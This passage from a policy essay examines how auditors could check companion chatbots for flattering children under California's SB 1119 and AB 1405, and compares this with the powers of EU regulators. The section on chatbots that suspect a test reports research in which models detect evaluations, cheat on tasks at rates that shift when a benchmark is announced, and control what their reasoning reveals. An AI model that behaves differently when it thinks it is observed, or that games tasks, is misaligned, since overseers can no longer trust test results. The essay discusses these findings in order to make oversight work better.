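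Automated tests are inexpensive to repeat, but operators who know the test conversations can train the chatbot to do well on those without improving the rest of its behavior. The auditor would therefore have to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Tests that need people are harder to repeat on a company's release schedule. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers of advanced AI models said they were getting far less time than before.

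The tested version may also differ from the one that children use. An operator can run several versions at once to compare them, and a model that an auditor reaches through a programming interface may lack the app's standing instructions, memory and age settings. The best remedy is for the operator to record the exact version and settings behind every conversation, so that an auditor can check whether the tested configuration was the one in common use. SB 1119 does not specifically require such records.

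### What a test account misses

If a chatbot flatters users who have confided in it for months, an auditor who tests it for five days with a new account may never see the flattery. The problem is worse if the chatbot treats susceptible users differently, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiments did when only 2% of its simulated users rewarded bad advice.

California's default limits on memory help a little. Where memory is on, an auditor could maintain test accounts for months and play a consistent user on each, including some who say the chatbot is their only friend. This is slow, and the auditor has to guess which kinds of user matter.

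Real conversation logs would show which users get the most flattery, but they contain children's private information. SB 1119 limits how operators share a child's personal information, except when sharing is necessary to comply with the law. An operator could argue that an audit of internal controls doesn't require sharing logs. The auditor could answer that nobody can tell whether a control against flattery works without looking at conversations.

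As a compromise, the operator could run the auditor's judge model on its own servers and give the auditor only counts and a small sample of conversations, with names and other identifying details removed. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations in a broadly similar way. The auditor would still need proof that the operator had included all the relevant logs, and a child can be recognizable from a story even without a name.

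Researchers outside the company will see less than the June draft would have allowed. Aggregated audit data would have been of limited use for studying flattery because it wouldn't have included conversations, but it would have let researchers compare operators and notice if one auditor passed everybody. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general had asked for more than the draft would have allowed. They wanted academics and civil society groups to be free to evaluate systems before release and publish the results without the company's approval.

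### Auditors whom the operator pays

The operator chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who interprets "disproportionate" strictly may lose business to one who interprets it leniently, even if both are honest.

AB 1405 addresses the more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, hold interests that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with the operator during the audit. Nobody who had a major role in the audited work within the past year can join the audit team. The law expressly allows the operator to pay auditors a reasonable amount. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the operator for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule, so an auditor can join the company soon after giving it a favorable report.

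The timing also leaves a gap. The version of SB 1119's audit section that should apply leaves auditor independence to AB 1405, whose ban on unregistered auditors begins on January 1, 2029, the same day the first audits are due. An operator that hires an unregistered auditor in 2028 may therefore face little more than SB 1119's requirement of an "independent third-party auditor". The unused version of the section has its own independence rules, including a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result.

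The standard remedy is for a public body to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Economists led by Esther Duflo tried this with pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, and added random checks of the auditors' measurements. Auditors became much less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits, and the factories polluted less. The experiment is encouraging, but the checkers in Gujarat could verify a reading by measuring the same chimney again. A second assessment of a chatbot's praise would be just another opinion unless the state had first settled on a rubric.

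AB 1405 makes audit reports more informative. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gap in access. If an operator withholds its logs, the auditor would probably have to report that, but the operator doesn't have to include it in its summary for the attorney general.

### Chatbots that suspect a test

A chatbot can also behave differently because it detects that it is being audited. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

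A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't by itself make the test worthless, because the model may behave the same way anyway. Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticizes the company for giving almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much.

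A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

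In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned behavior and so hinted at the test's purpose.

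Both experiments concern AI agents carrying out tasks, and nobody appears to have published a similar one on chatbots that flatter children. If the pattern holds there too, the danger is a test whose purpose is easy to guess. A prompt that consists of a bad essay and the question "Is this good?" is easy to recognize as a test of flattery. An auditor could hide the essay and question in an ordinary homework session, with spelling mistakes, a change of subject and a complaint about a teacher.

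The auditor could also run each scenario twice, once unchanged and once with a line announcing a test of flattery. A large difference in the responses would show that the chatbot adjusts its praise when told about the test. A small difference is harder to interpret, because testing may not affect the chatbot's praise, or the chatbot may have already detected the test in the unchanged version.

Auditors can avoid that ambiguity by comparing test results with real conversations, though this again requires access to the logs. If trained raters find excessive praise in 2% of test conversations and 6% of similar real ones, the test understates the problem, whatever the reason. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is less reliable, because AISI finds that recent models are better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

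### Reports from users and employees

Complaints can arrive at any time between audits, which happen every two years. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, treat investigating incidents as a separate part of AI oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring during use. SB 1119 requires operators to let anyone report an incident involving a risk to children, and the attorney general must open a public complaints channel by January 1, 2028. When an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years, and those records could determine the outcome of a case like the Raines'.

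Incident reports will be much less useful for flattery. Only half of the adults in Shi and colleagues' study noticed flattery even with an honest reply beside it, and a child is unlikely to report a chatbot for praising her essay. Complaints also don't show how common a problem is, because a very popular chatbot might draw a hundred reports even if it rarely misbehaves. The June draft would have let people read other reports submitted to the same operator, which could have helped parents and journalists notice a pattern, but legislators removed that provision.

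An operator's employees are better placed than an auditor to notice problems. An engineer may know that a new training signal made the chatbot more effusive, or that managers chose the benchmark because the chatbot would pass it. AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report that the auditor is breaking the rules, but SB 1119 has no equivalent for the operator's staff. California's general labor law already protects workers who report suspected violations to the government, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law. A vague word like "disproportionate" in the legal standard makes that harder to judge. If the standard set a maximum failure rate, a cautious engineer would have a definite violation to report.

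### Powers of European authorities

European authorities can demand much more than a Californian auditor, but they don't check companion chatbots on a regular schedule. The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which also applies to AI systems under the AI Act, lets national authorities require documents, technical specifications and data, and inspect a company's premises without notice. They can also acquire a product under a cover identity and reverse-engineer it. This would let an investigator pose as a lonely widower and talk to a chatbot for weeks without the company knowing.

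Authorities can obtain the training and testing data, and in some circumstances the source code, of systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. Most companion chatbots aren't in that class, so an authority investigating one would have to rely on its general powers. Where the AI Office is in charge, it can appoint the auditors itself, so that the operator doesn't choose them.

The Digital Services Act requires only very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits, at their own expense. The maker of a small companion app could therefore go years without any outside check in Europe, as it could in California until 2032.
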